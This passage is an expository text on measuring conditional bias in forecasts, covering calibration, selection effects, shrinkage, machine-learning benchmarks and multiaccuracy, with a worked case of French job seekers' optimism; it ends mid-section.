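Supermarket sales give an even simpler example. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, points out that every item that sold nothing on a given day must have been overpredicted, because nobody forecasts negative sales and any item that might sell has an expected value above zero. The best-selling items will mostly have been underpredicted. The outcome alone doesn't determine what a good forecaster should have predicted. As Tichy notes, ten sales is probably a record day for luxury cars at a small dealer and a poor day for orange juice at a supermarket, so the ideal forecast would have been below ten for the cars and above ten for the juice.

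Lerch and colleagues show that this kind of evaluation can reverse the ranking of forecasters. In their simulation, x has a variance of 1/3 and u of 2/3, so most of the variation is luck. The "perfect" forecaster reports x, the "unconditional" forecaster always reports 0, and the "extremist" always reports x plus 2.5. The table gives their mean squared errors over 10,000 cases.

| Forecaster | All cases | Cases with outcomes above 1.64 (the highest 5%) |
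|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme cases. Outcomes above 1.64 average about 2.06, and the perfect forecast for them averages a third of that, 0.69, which is about 1.4 too low. The extremist adds 2.5 to the perfect forecast, which makes it about 1.1 too high and so slightly closer. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma, since a forecaster who expects to be questioned only after a catastrophe does well to predict one every time. The problem fades as outcomes become more predictable, because extreme outcomes then depend less on luck.

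The same reversal appeared in real data. Over the 106 quarters from 1985 to mid-2011, a model whose parameters could change over time forecast American growth better than a simpler model with fixed parameters. For forecasts four quarters ahead, it scored 0.329 against 0.359 on a measure of probability forecasts where lower is better. In the tenth or so of quarters with the lowest growth, the simpler model did better, with 0.870 against 0.970, but a tenth of 106 quarters is too few to rank models reliably. In the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models seemed to predict inflation a year ahead better than inflation in the current quarter, which is hard to believe.

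Economists show a similar pattern. Lerch and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Denrell and Fang of the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters. The forecasters who best predicted extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall, so correctly predicting a rare event was a sign of poor judgment.

An evaluator who cares about extreme events can still study them by choosing cases based on the forecasts. For example, the evaluator can take every year for which an economist put the chance of a financial crisis at 10% and check whether a crisis occurred in about a tenth of them.

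### Grouping by the forecast

The forecast itself meets both rules for X, because it precedes the outcome and the forecaster knew it. Using it as X gives a calibration check, which compares each forecast value with the average outcome that followed. A forecaster is calibrated if outcomes average 3 after forecasts of 3, 5 after forecasts of 5, and so on. A rational forecaster without noise passes this check by the law of iterated expectations.

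A failed check is harder to interpret. In the earlier example, where x and u have variances of 1, the forecaster might report F = x + v, where v is independent noise with a variance of 0.5. The forecasts then have a variance of 1.5, of which x contributes two thirds. When the forecast is 3, on average 2 comes from x and 1 from noise, so the outcomes average 2. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) shows that in this setup, for any noise variance, the average outcome is the forecast divided by one plus that variance.

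Anyone relying on a forecast of 3 should expect 2, so the overprediction of 1 is real. It arises because high forecasts are more likely to contain positive noise, so the noise doesn't average out among cases with the same forecast. It doesn't come from a biased belief, because for any given x the forecasts average exactly x.

Another forecaster might have no noise but exaggerate everything, reporting F = 1.5x. A forecast of 3 then means x is 2, so outcomes again average 2. The table gives the average errors of both forecasters and the optimal one under three ways of grouping.

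| Forecaster | Cases with x = 2 | Cases with a forecast of 3 | Cases with an outcome of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal, F = x | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Noisy, F = x + v | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Exaggerating, F = 1.5x | +1 | +1 | −0.5 |

The noisy and exaggerating forecasters have the same average error at every value of the forecast, not just at 3, so an evaluator can't tell them apart from the averages in a calibration check. Grouping by x separates them, but requires a record of x. Grouping by outcome makes the exaggerator look like the best of the three.

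Psychologists met this difficulty in studies of confidence. Studies that grouped people's judgments by the true probability tended to find them too cautious, while those that grouped similar judgments by the stated probability tended to find them overconfident. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, argued that random error in the judgments can produce both results. The noisy forecaster in the table shows much the same pattern. When the outcome is 2, its forecasts are 1 too low, and when it forecasts 3, the outcomes are 1 lower than forecast. Researchers continued to dispute how much of the overconfidence in real experiments comes from noise, including in a critique in the same journal, *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000). Overconfidence matters to anyone who has to act on the judgments, whatever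 its cause, but the remedy depends on the cause, because telling people to be less extreme would do little to reduce noise.

*Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) describes the distinction between calibration and lack of bias using a scatter diagram of stated against true probabilities. Any such diagram has two regression lines, one predicting the true probability from the stated one and the other predicting the stated probability from the true one. A forecaster is calibrated if the first line is the diagonal, and unbiased, in the paper's sense, if the second line is. The two lines nearly coincide when errors are small, so the distinction matters most for noisy forecasters.

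A forecaster can pass a calibration check without using all the available information. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) points out that a forecast is calibrated exactly when it equals the conditional expectation given *some* information set, which could be very small. An office that knows about permits but forecasts 15 months for every project is perfectly calibrated, because its projects take 15 months on average and there is only one forecast value to check. Grouping by permit reveals the errors of −2 and +2, so an evaluator with good records should group by other characteristics as well as by the forecast.

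### How finely to divide the cases

Broad groups can hide biases that offset each other. Tichy gives the example of a supermarket that overpredicts sales of fast-selling items and underpredicts sales of slow ones. If half of the items have forecasts of 12 and sell 10 on average, and the other half have forecasts of 2 and sell 4, the errors of +2 and −2 average to zero. The store runs out of some goods and throws others away, while its forecasts appear unbiased overall. Even randomly swapping forecasts between items would leave the average error unchanged.

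A broad group's bias also depends on its mix of cases. The planning office's original bias of −3 months was the average of −5 for projects that needed permits and −1 for the rest, with equal numbers of each. If 80% of next year's projects need permits, the average bias will be −4.2 months, even though the office's bias for each type of project hasn't changed. Correcting next year's forecasts by 3 months would leave a bias of −1.2 months.

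Narrow groups avoid both problems but contain fewer cases. Suppose the evaluator divides the 1,000 projects into 40 groups of 25 by type, size and region. Even if the projects are independent, the standard error in each group is 4/√25 = 0.8 months, compared with 0.13 months for the full sample. A bias of 1 month would be very clear in the full sample but hard to distinguish from chance in a single group.

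Searching many groups also produces chance findings. If each group has a 5% chance of appearing biased when it isn't, an evaluator who tests 40 unbiased groups should expect two false alarms, and has an 87% chance of at least one if the groups are independent. The group with the largest apparent underprediction would on average show an error of about −1.7 months through luck alone. The evaluator could then easily invent a plausible explanation, such as that planners neglect small projects in the north.

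The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 40 groups, each test is allowed a 0.125% false-alarm rate instead of 5%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. The correction also makes real biases harder to find. The average error in a group of 25 has to exceed 2.6 months, instead of 1.6, before the evaluator counts it as evidence of bias, and the chance of detecting a true bias of 2 months falls from about 71% to 23%.

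That drawback grows with the number of tests the evaluator runs, so a few groups chosen in advance are better than many chosen after looking at the errors. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) takes this approach, comparing forecasters' calibration on two types of event and applying the Bonferroni correction to two joint hypotheses. It also repeats the analysis with only one forecast per forecaster for each event, because ten updates to a forecast are all scored against the same outcome.

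No group size is ideal for every dataset. A sensible starting point is to divide the cases wherever there is reason to expect the bias to differ, or where forecast users would act differently, and to stop when the standard errors become as large as the biases that would matter. Methods that pool information across groups, such as shrinkage and machine learning, allow somewhat finer divisions.

### When the outcome exists only for some cases

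Even well-chosen groups can give a misleading estimate of bias if cases are missing for reasons connected with the outcome. Suppose the office starts 1,000 projects on the same day, correctly forecasts an average of 15 months, and asks for an evaluation after 15 months. Only about half of the projects have finished by then. If durations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 months, the finished projects took 11.8 months on average. The office seems to overpredict by 3.2 months because the evaluator has no durations for the slower projects. Waiting for all the projects to finish removes this error.

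Waiting for the outcome doesn't help when a decision prevented it from occurring. A judge who decides whether to release a defendant before trial has to predict whether that person will return to court. If the judge orders detention, nobody learns whether the prediction was right. Economists call this the selective labels problem, because the outcome, or label, exists only for the cases the decision-maker selected.

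One possible solution is to assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same age, charge and criminal record, which statisticians call "missing at random given the recorded characteristics". *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses this assumption to obtain exact estimates, but warns that judges may see things that aren't in the data. If a judge detains people who seem evasive in court, and evasive people are more likely to abscond, an evaluator who relies on the assumption will underestimate the detained defendants' risk and conclude that the judge overestimated it.

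Rambachan (2024) showed in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* that, without further assumptions, no pattern of release decisions can prove that a judge predicts badly. Some combination of preferences and private information would explain any set of decisions if the missing outcomes could take any value, or if every characteristic of a defendant could affect how much the judge minds detaining them.

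Two restrictions make a test possible. One is a limit on the missing outcomes, obtained by comparing judges. New York City assigns defendants to judges almost at random, so different judges see similar people. In an invented example, a strict judge releases 60% of defendants with a certain record, and 10% of those released fail to appear, which is 6% of all defendants with that record. From these figures alone, the failure rate of the 40% in detention could be anything from 0 to 100%. A lenient judge releases 90% of similar defendants, and 12% of those fail to appear, which is 10.8% of the total. The remaining 10% might all have appeared or all have failed to, so the failure rate for everyone with this record is between 10.8% and 20.8%. Subtracting the strict judge's 6% leaves between 4.8% and 14.8% of the total, all from the 40% that the strict judge detained. The failure rate of that group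 would therefore have been between 12% and 37%.

The other restriction is that some characteristics affect the judge's decisions only through the predicted risk. Rambachan allows for judges to be racially prejudiced, for example, but assumes that a history of missing court matters only as evidence about the future. Among defendants who differ only in such characteristics, a judge with accurate beliefs should release those below some level of risk and detain those above it. The released defendants in any group should then fail to appear no more often than the detained defendants in any other group would have. If people with a different record fail to appear 40% of the time after this strict judge releases them, while the detained group would have failed at most 37% of the time, the judge has ranked them wrongly. Private information can't explain this, because a judge who used it well would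 still release the safer defendants.

Rambachan applied tests of this kind to New York City judges' decisions from 2008 to 2013 and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes. Their beliefs responded too little to the difference between defendants at predictably low and predictably high risk. The 20% is a lower bound, since a judge who passes the test may still make mistakes that the limits are too wide to reveal. The estimate also depends on the assumption about preferences. If judges released some high-risk defendants out of sympathy for their circumstances, rather than because they misjudged the risk, the test could count those releases as prediction mistakes.

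A similar problem arises in medicine, where Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) studied how emergency doctors decide which patients to test for a heart attack. Test results exist only for the patients whom the doctors chose to test, so a low rate of positive results could reveal unnecessary testing but couldn't show whether the doctors had missed anyone. For untested patients, the researchers used later health records, where a heart attack or death soon after the visit suggests that a test might have helped. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) lists such substitute outcomes among the usual remedies for selective labels, along with filling in missing outcomes from observed ones and using differences between decision-makers. A substitute can mislead if it doesn't closely track the real outcome. For example, a patient with a blocked artery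 can stay well for months, which would make a mistaken decision not to test look sound.

### When someone chose the option with the best forecast

Selection can also depend on the forecasts themselves. Suppose a client asks three contractors how long a job will take and hires the one with the shortest estimate. All three would take 15 months on average, and their estimates vary independently around 15 with a standard deviation of 2 months. None of them is biased, but the lowest of three such estimates averages 13.3 months. An evaluator who has only the winning estimates would find an average error of −1.7 months and could easily blame the contractors' optimism.

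Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe the same effect for people who choose the option with the highest estimated value. If three options all have a true value of zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, and so does the disappointment. The disappointment shrinks when the true values differ, because luck then has less influence on the choice. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler reported an average disappointment of 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart and 0.21 when they are 2 apart, replacing their original figures of 0.22 and 0.05. The estimate is noticeably too high even in the second case, where the decision-maker picks the best option 92% of the time.

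Auctions have a version of this called the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) reports that in classroom auctions, winning bids for a jar worth $8.00 averaged $10.01. In a 1969 sale of oil leases in Alaska, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. The jar is better evidence of overpayment because its value was known. The oil bids show how widely companies disagreed, but some winners may have had better information about what was underground.

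The optimizer's curse is consistent with the earlier result that grouping by the forecast is safe for a rational forecaster, because Smith and Winkler's estimates are unbiased but not calibrated. For any given true value, the estimates average to that value, just as the noisy forecaster's reports average x for any x. If each estimate were instead the expected true value given all the estimates, choosing the highest would cause no disappointment on average, because the estimate would already account for everything that determined the choice. Smith and Winkler therefore use Bayesian methods to pull each estimate towards the value one would have expected before making it, and they pull noisier estimates more strongly.

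Calibration on past cases may not be enough, though. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a model is accurate and calibrated on historical data from randomly assigned treatments. The model is wrong only in a region with very few cases, so its errors there hardly affect its overall accuracy. But the treatment it rates most highly lies in that region, and the model predicts a large benefit from it when the real benefit is zero. Splitting the data into separate samples for fitting and checking doesn't prevent this, because both samples contain few cases from that region.

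An evaluator should also specify which disappointment to measure. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes the gap between the winning estimate and the chosen option's true value from the gap between that estimate and the best option's true value. Only the first gap is a forecast error. When the decision-maker picks the wrong option, the first gap is larger than the second by exactly the value lost.

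The best evidence that the contractors are biased would come from jobs that the client assigned without looking at their estimates, for example by rotation. If the estimates for those jobs are also 1.7 months too short on average, competition for the work can't explain the error.

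## Estimating the conditional bias

After choosing the cases and characteristics, the evaluator can estimate the conditional bias by averaging the errors in each group. When groups are small or numerous, regression, shrinkage and machine learning often do better because they use information from other groups, but they require assumptions about how the groups' biases are related.

### Group averages

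A group's average error is the easiest estimate to explain and requires no assumption about other groups. It also works for probability forecasts, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a job seeker puts the chance of finding work within three months at 50%. The error is −50 percentage points if the person finds work and +50 points otherwise. The bias is 50% minus the person's true chance, which nobody observes. Crépon, Frot and Gaillac (2026), in *Biases-Informed Job Search Guidance*, call the error an "unbiased signal" of the bias, because the two have the same average among job seekers who share characteristics they knew about when they made their forecasts.

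One person's forecast error is an extremely noisy measure of their bias. If the true chance is 30%, luck alone gives the error a standard deviation of 46 percentage points, so it takes about 320 people to measure a group's average bias to within 5 points with 95% confidence. Crépon and colleagues surveyed over 25,000 French job seekers in eight quarterly waves from October 2021 to July 2023. On average, the job seekers overestimated their chance of finding work within a month by 24 points and within a year by 10 points.

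### Regressing the error on known characteristics

A regression describes the bias as a sum of contributions from different characteristics:

F − y = a + c₁X₁ + c₂X₂ + … + u

Here u is whatever the characteristics don't predict, and the rest of the right-hand side is the estimate of b(X). If the characteristics only mark separate groups, the regression reproduces the group averages. Regression helps when groups are combinations of several characteristics. Suppose the planning office's 1,000 projects fall evenly into 40 groups, one for each combination of two types, five sizes and four regions. Separate averages require 40 estimates, each with a standard error of 0.8 months. A regression that adds up the effects of type, size and region has only nine coefficients, and the standard error for each group falls to 0.38 months.

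The gain depends on each type of project adding the same bias in every region. If only the northern planners underestimate permit delays, the regression attributes part of their bias to permit projects in every region. The evaluator can add a term for northern permit projects, but adding a term for every combination of region and project type gives the same estimates as 40 separate averages.

A forecaster's own past errors can also serve as characteristics, provided that the outcomes were known before the new forecast. *Measuring Biases in Expectation Formation* (Kučinskas and Peters, 2018) gives the example of an analyst who forecasts inflation, which tends to persist. If the analyst adjusts too little after an unexpected rise, the next forecast will probably also be too low, so errors of the same sign follow one another. If the analyst adjusts too much, the signs tend to alternate. Regressing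 later errors on earlier ones therefore measures the bias without a model of inflation. Applied to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the method showed underreaction for up to a year after news arrived. Kučinskas and Peters stress that this is evidence only of statistical bias, since inattention, psychology and career concerns could all produce it.

### The Mincer–Zarnowitz regression

The best-known test of this kind uses the forecast itself as the characteristic. Named after Mincer and Zarnowitz, it regresses outcomes on forecasts:

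y = α + βF + u

If each forecast equals the conditional expectation, α is 0 and β is 1. Subtracting the fitted outcome from the forecast gives the conditional bias at each value of the forecast:

b(F) = −α + (1 − β)F

Suppose α is 3 months and β is 0.7. Forecasts of 10 months are then right on average, but projects forecast to take 20 months take 17 on average, and those forecast to take 5 months take 6.5. The evaluator should test α and β together, because forecasts can be biased even when one of the two equals its unbiased value. For example, if β is exactly 1 but α is 3 months, forecasts of every length are 3 months too low on average.

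Crépon and colleagues ran this regression on whether people found work within three months and estimated a slope of 0.414, with a standard error of 0.015. If one group's stated chances were 10 percentage points higher than another's, about 4 points more of its members found work. The average error therefore rose by about 6 points for every 10-point rise in the stated chance.

The stated chances explained about 7% of the variation in who found work. The fair comparison is 36%, the most that perfect forecasters would have explained with forecasts as spread out as these, because a probability can't determine a yes-or-no outcome. We can't tell from the low slope whether people exaggerate or answer with noise, because grouping by the forecast gives the same pattern for both.

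### Shrinking small groups toward the overall average

A small group's average error is unbiased but unreliable, while the average over all groups is reliable but may not apply to that group. Shrinkage combines them:

estimate = w × (group average) + (1 − w) × (overall average)

w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n)

τ² is the variance of true biases between groups, and σ²/n is the squared standard error of the group's average. The group's own data get more weight when the group is larger and when true biases vary more between groups.

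Suppose the office's overall average error is −3 months, the groups' true biases have a standard deviation of 1 month, and luck on each project has a standard deviation of 4 months. The table shows the estimated bias for a group with an average error of −5 months.

| Projects in the group | Weight on the group's own average | Estimated bias (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24 | −3.5 |
| 25 | 0.61 | −4.2 |
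| 100 | 0.86 | −4.7 |
| 400 | 0.96 | −4.9 |

For groups of 25, the expected squared error of the estimate is 0.64 with the group's own average and 1.00 with the overall average. Shrinking the group's average toward the overall average lowers the error to 0.39. Charles Stein showed in 1956 that biased estimates of this general kind can have lower expected squared error than unbiased ones.

The evaluator has to estimate τ² from the data. Group averages differ partly because of luck, so their variance overstates the real differences. If the 40 averages have a variance of 1.64 and luck accounts for 0.64, the remaining 1.00 is the estimate of τ². If luck accounts for all of the variance, the data give no reason to treat the groups differently.

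Shrinkage does badly for a group whose bias really is unusual. If the true bias of one group of 25 is −7 months, its estimate will average only −5.4. An evaluator who has reason to expect this, such as for a regional office that uses its own planning method, should leave that group out of the pooling. Shrinkage also can't remove a common shock, which shifts the overall average along with all the groups.

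### Predicting the error directly

Machine-learning algorithms can search for groups and combinations of characteristics that the evaluator didn't think of. The direct method is to train an algorithm to predict the error, F − y, from X. If the algorithm minimizes squared error, it estimates the average error given X, which is b(X). Characteristics fixed in advance can't predict luck, so any pattern that holds up in new, independent cases is bias.

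A flexible algorithm can also fit chance variation in its training data, so Crépon and colleagues split the sample. They train the algorithm on one part, use it to predict errors in the other, and regress the actual errors there on the predicted ones. A slope of 1 means that when predicted errors differ by 10 points, actual errors also differ by 10 points on average. A slope well below 1 would show that the algorithm had exaggerated the differences. They repeat the procedure over 100 random splits because the result from a single split could be due to chance.

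The slope was close to 1 for all four algorithms tested. This shows that the predicted differences were about the right size, but not that the algorithms found every difference. In the planning example, an algorithm that used only permits would have a slope of 1 but miss any bias related to region.

Three of the algorithms performed about equally well. The researchers used one of them, XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, to sort job seekers into four groups.

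| Label | Share of job seekers | Average three-month error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimists | 16.3% | −13 |
| Rational | 27.4% | +8 |
| Optimists | 23.8% | +25 |
| Over-optimists | 32.7% | +39 |

The labels are approximate, since even the "rational" group overestimated its chances by 8 points. The boundaries between groups also depend on the algorithm. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, classified 20.3% of people as pessimists, with an average error of −10 points.

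A good estimate of bias may explain little of the variation in individual errors. In an ordinary regression, demographics, target occupation and region explained about 5% of the variation in three-month errors. Much of the variation comes from which people happened to find work, so the low percentage doesn't mean the regression failed.

### Subtracting a benchmark forecast

The alternative is to train an algorithm to predict the outcome instead of the error. The result is a benchmark forecast, ŷ(X), which estimates the conditional expectation E(y|X). The evaluator then subtracts it from the forecast and averages the difference within each group:

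average of F − ŷ(X) = b(X) − [ŷ(X) − E(y|X)]

The term in brackets is the benchmark's own bias. If the benchmark is 2 months too high for some group, a perfect forecaster will seem to underpredict by 2 months for that group.

The benchmark method can use far more data because it can include cases that nobody forecast. Suppose the planning office forecast only 25 projects in a group but has records of 2,500 similar ones. The average error of the 25 forecasts has a standard error of 0.8 months. The average duration of the 2,500 projects has a standard error of 0.08 months, so comparing the office's constant forecast of 12 months with that average is ten times as precise. The comparison is valid only if the two sets of projects are alike and the chance variation in their durations is independent from project to project.

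Crépon and colleagues asked job seekers for their chance of receiving at least one job offer within three months. They compared the answers with a benchmark built from the offers that respondents reported at their second interview, and found that job seekers underestimated their chance by 22 points.

The benchmark left out people who had found work before the second interview, because they might have searched for less than three months. But everyone who found work through an offer had received at least one, so leaving them out probably made the benchmark too low and understated the pessimism. Respondents also probably didn't take the question about receiving at least one offer literally, because their average stated chance was only slightly higher for at least one offer (45%) than for at least three (41%).

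Regularization is a less obvious source of bias. It pulls a model's coefficients toward zero so that they depend less on chance patterns in the training data. Ridge regression, a common form, does this by adding a penalty λ to the denominator of the coefficient. Suppose forecasters see a signal z that is the quantity of interest plus measurement noise, each with a variance of 1. The best forecast is then z × 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5z, but a benchmark fitted with λ = 0.5 predicts z × 1/(1 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.4z. When z is 10, a perfect forecaster predicts 5 and the benchmark predicts 4, so the forecaster appears to overpredict by 1. When z is −10, the forecaster appears to underpredict by 1. The evaluator would wrongly conclude that the forecaster exaggerates.

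The penalty can still improve predictions, because it may reduce variance by more than it increases squared bias. *Behavioral Machine Learning?* (Frank, Gao and Yang, 2025) found that machine-learning forecasts of company earnings had a 7% lower mean squared error than human analysts' forecasts from 1986 to 2019. But recent revisions to the machine-learning forecasts predicted their errors as strongly as analysts' revisions predicted theirs, so both failed a standard test of rationality. The most accurate benchmark is therefore not always the best one for measuring bias.

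An evaluator can measure the benchmark's own average error in cases that were not used for training, and correct for it. If these are the same cases that the forecaster predicted, the correction undoes the whole exercise:

average of (F − ŷ) + average of (ŷ − y) = average of (F − y)

The benchmark cancels out, leaving the plain group average. The benchmark adds information only when the evaluator can check it on additional cases or has other good reasons to trust it.

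### Benchmarks that remember the outcome

A language model trained on text from 2025 may have learned what inflation was in 2023, in which case its "forecast" for 2023 partly repeats the outcome. This makes it less reliable as a benchmark, even though it can process the same reports and news as the forecaster.

Suppose the benchmark moves a share k of the way from an honest forecast to the outcome. For a forecaster without noise, the difference between the forecast and the benchmark is then

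F − ŷ = bias + k × (rational error)

The planning office's project lasted 19 months. An honest benchmark would be 15 months, which gives the correct bias of −3. With k = 0.5, the benchmark is 17 months and the apparent bias is −5, because half of the bad luck counts as the office's mistake. Over many independent projects this luck would average out, but a shock that affected every project would not. If a wet winter delayed them all by 2 months, the average apparent bias would be −4.

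Comparisons of accuracy can mislead even without a common shock. The honest benchmark has a mean squared error of 16, which falls to 4 when k = 0.5. An evaluator who accepted the 4 as correct would conclude that better use of the available information could have removed three quarters of the uncertainty that is in fact unavoidable.

A model can memorize an outcome without using it in a forecast, so *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) separates how much of a particular company's result the model memorized during training from the model's general tendency to use memorized results in its forecasts. The paper tests for each with its own regression.

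*Reading or Remembering?* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models that interpret central-bank statements. It tests them under realistic conditions, giving them only the data available on the forecast date and scoring them against the first published estimate of the outcome. Modern models had memorized economic outcomes from after the forecast date. It is unclear whether this made their forecasts more accurate, because an economic series has too few observations to detect such a gain. It is safer to use a model whose training text ends before the forecast date, or to forecast events that happened after the model's training.

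### Multiaccuracy

Groups usually overlap. A project can be large, northern and in need of a permit, and a benchmark should be right on average for each of those groups. Computer scientists call this requirement multiaccuracy. For a prediction f(X) and a collection C of groups, it requires that

|E[c(X)(f(X) − y)]| ≤ α for every c in C

Here c(X) is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, and α is a small tolerance (unrelated to the α in the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression). If a benchmark meets this requirement with α = 0, its average error is zero in every group, so subtracting it from a forecast gives the correct average bias for each group.

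*Multiaccuracy* (2018) describes how to check a prediction without testing every group by hand. A learning algorithm, called an auditor, searches for a function of the characteristics that correlates with f − y. If it finds one, the evaluator uses it to correct the prediction, then runs the auditor again. Like the direct method, the auditor learns to predict the error.

The example below has equal numbers of projects in four categories. Each column gives the average errors in months after one more correction.

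| Projects | Start | After correcting by permit | After also correcting by region |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, permit | −6 | −1 | 0 |
| North, no permit | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| South, permit | −4 | +1 | 0 |
| South, no permit | 0 | +1 | 0 |

Permit projects start with an average error of −5 months and the others with −1, so the first step adds 5 months to the forecasts for permit projects and 1 month to the rest. The second step adds 1 month in the north and subtracts 1 in the south. If the four combinations of permit status and region contain unequal numbers of projects, correcting by region can undo part of the correction by permit status, so the evaluator has to repeat the steps. *Multigroup Robustness* (2024) uses the entire dataset for every audit, whereas standard versions draw fresh data each time. Reusing data corrects the average errors in that dataset, but part of the correction may fit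 random noise.

Multiaccuracy limits the average error only for the groups in C. Suppose the errors are +2 months for northern projects with permits and southern projects without them, and −2 months for the other two categories, with all four categories the same size. The average errors for north, south, permit and no permit are all zero, yet every category has a bias of 2 months. The limit is also looser for small groups, because the formula multiplies a group's average error by its share of all cases. With a tolerance of 0.1 months, a group containing 2% of the projects could have an average error of 5 months.

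### Pessimists and optimists among French job seekers

Crépon, Frot and Gaillac (2026), in *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases*, applied the direct method to new people. They trained an algorithm on earlier survey waves, for which they knew both the forecasts and the outcomes. The predictors were each person's stated chance of finding work within three months and administrative data such as age, education, past unemployment, region and target occupation. They then chose the cutoff in predicted error that best separated two groups, and called the people below it pessimists and the rest optimists.

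Each of 52,465 job seekers was classified on completing a new survey in October 2023. The table covers the control group, who received no advice that might have changed their outcomes.

| Group | People | Average stated chance | Found work within three months | Average error (points) | Standard error of the share who found work (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimists | 3,443 | 15.8% | 18.8% | −3.0 | 0.7 |
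| Optimists | 7,048 | 59.0% | 31.0% | +28.0 | 0.6 |

The standard error of a proportion is √[p(1 − p)/n]. For the pessimists, this is √(0.188 × 0.812/3,443) = 0.0067, or about 0.7 percentage points. If people's luck was independent, the 95% range for the pessimists' chance of finding work is about 17.5% to 20.1%, which excludes the 15.8% they stated. For the optimists, the range is about 29.9% to 32.1%, far below the 59.0% they stated.

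The stated chance was one of the predictors, so the groups partly reflect who gave low and high answers. The regression from the earlier waves gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Across both groups, the average stated chance was 44.8% and 27.0% found work, an average error of +17.8 points. With the earlier slope of 0.414, each additional point in the stated chance adds 0.586 points to the error. Stated chances alone would then predict these average errors:

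Pessimists: 17.8 + 0.586 × (15.8 − 44.8) = +0.8 points

Optimists: 17.8 + 0.586 × (59.0 − 44.8) = +26.1 points

The actual errors were −3.0 and +28.0, so one would expect most of the 31-point gap between the groups from their answers alone. The calculation is approximate because the slope may have been different in October 2023.

Any noise in the answers doesn't average out within groups that depend on those answers. The pessimists' outcomes could therefore exceed their answers even if their usual beliefs were accurate or too optimistic. But noise averages to zero over the whole sample, so it can't explain the overall average error of +17.8 points. The evidence that job seekers are too optimistic overall is therefore much stronger than the evidence that a third of them are too pessimistic.

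The difference in outlook between pessimists and optimists seems to last. Before the trial, pessimists in the control group put the chance that an application in their target occupation would lead to an offer at 20.5% on average, and optimists put it at 30.9%. In a follow-up survey about a month later, the control group averages were 17.9% and 27.7%, so the gap had barely changed, although only about a quarter of participants gave usable answers. These surveys don't show which group was closer to the truth. A better test would classify people by one survey answer and measure the error of their next one, so that noise in the first answer couldn't affect the result.

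All the outcomes also come from a single season, so the standard errors don't account for any common shock. If hiring that autumn was unexpectedly strong and raised the pessimists' rate by 3 points, that would explain their apparent pessimism. A shock could explain the optimists' error only if it cut their rate almost in half. The earlier waves make that unlikely, because average optimism was similar in all eight.

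A 3-point error also depends on which jobs the researchers counted. The main text of Crépon and colleagues includes jobs that started in October, while an appendix includes jobs from September. Under both counts, some jobs may have begun before the person answered the survey, which would make the pessimists look more pessimistic than they were.

### Why the result applies to groups

Crépon and colleagues say they can't guarantee that everyone they call a pessimist underestimates their own chance of finding work. A person either finds work or doesn't, and neither result reveals what the chance was. Suppose every pessimist stated 15.8%, but half had a true chance of 5% and the other half 32.6%. On average 18.8% would find work, as in the data, yet the first half would be overestimating their chances by 10.8 percentage points. The administrative records might not distinguish the two halves,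 in which case no algorithm using those records could.

A group average is still useful for deciding what advice to send to a group. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists different messages for pessimists and for everyone else. The researchers randomly assigned pessimists to receive suggestions of alternative occupations, a motivational message encouraging them to search more and apply for better-paid jobs, or neither. Optimists received either the suggestions or no advice.

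The motivational message raised pessimists' search time by 0.9 hours a week and the lowest wage they would accept by 1.9%. It also raised the share who found work within 12 months by 2.2 percentage points, from 40.7% in the control group. The occupational suggestions led optimists who already used the employment service's website to apply for more jobs, but had no detectable effect on whether optimists found work.

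These results show that the message helped its recipients, but they don't confirm that those people had underestimated their chances. Their measured beliefs hardly changed, and Crépon and colleagues think the message worked by raising aspirations. Because no optimists received it, the trial also can't show whether sending it only to pessimists was better than sending it to everyone.

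## Separating noise and private information from unavoidable uncertainty

After an evaluator subtracts the estimated bias from a set of forecasts, the remaining spread includes both avoidable noise and rational error. Its size also depends on private information, which is what the forecaster knows about the outcome that isn't in the evaluator's data.

Two planning offices have errors that look alike. The uninformed office is the original one, which can't find out which projects need permits, and it forecasts 12 months for every project. Its errors average −3 months and have a variance of 16, all of it rational error. The informed office knows which half of the projects need permits, although the evaluator's records don't show this. Its forecasts average 14 months for permit projects, which take 17 on average, and 10 months for the others, which take 13. Its forecasts are also noisy, each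 falling randomly 2 months above or below the office's average for that kind of project.

The informed office's errors also average −3 months and have a variance of 16, of which noise accounts for 4 and rational error for 12. Its knowledge of permits removed exactly as much variance as its noise added. An evaluator who corrected both offices for bias and attributed the remaining error to chance would be right about the uninformed office but wrong about the informed one, which could still lower its mean squared error by 4 by making the same forecast for similar projects.

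### The gap between a forecaster and a benchmark

De Silva and Thesmar separate these parts with the help of a benchmark forecast that uses only the observable characteristics, X. They start by splitting the outcome:

y = E(y|X) + z + e

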